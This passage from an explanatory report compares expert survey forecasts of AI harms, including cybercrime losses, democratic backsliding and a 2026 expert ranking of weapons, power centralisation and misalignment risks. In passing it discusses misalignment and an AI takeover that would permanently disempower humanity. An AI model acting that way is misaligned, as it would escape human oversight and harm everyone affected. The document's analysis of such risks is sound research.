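| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress makes the long-run risk of catastrophe five times as high but raises cybercrime losses by only about half. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary cybercrime can use AI much like today's, while the worst outcomes need more capable AI. But the difference could be due to speed or capability level, because the rapid-progress scenario has both faster progress and far more capable AI. The institute also didn't divide the deaths between misuse and misalignment.

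Its question about authoritarian government comes closer to a seizure of power. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among those ten to stay about the same. But a country can become authoritarian without a coup and without AI doing much to cause it.

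Forecasters expected different dangers when asked about less severe harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected this to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation ranked lower, alongside transport accidents.

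The most direct comparison of the threats comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

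| Risk | Chance if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The differences between these risks are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% range is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. Experts rated only the areas they knew about, so different people produced the figures in each row. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is much broader than a coup. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines another category, "loss of human agency", to include people delegating key decisions to AI. That category is the closest match to a gradual loss of control, but experts did not rank it among the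 five most severe risks.

Saeri and colleagues varied the safeguards in their scenarios but not the pace of progress, so each expert could assume a different pace. The experts answered before the Hugging Face attack and before METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their estimates may be too high, since AI risk specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than experienced forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, although those used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

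The threshold helps explain why Saeri and colleagues' experts rated weapons and cyberattacks slightly above misalignment, while Kauk's language models almost always chose loss of control. A cyberattack can do $100 billion in damage and still leave humanity in charge, whereas a takeover would, almost by definition, disempower humanity permanently. But a high threshold doesn't make misuse negligible. The median answers in the researcher survey that Martin drew on imply that about 40% of existential risk lay outside the main takeover scenarios. A respondent with that view could still have chosen loss of control in Kauk's survey, and the results would not have shown the 40% they assigned to other scenarios.
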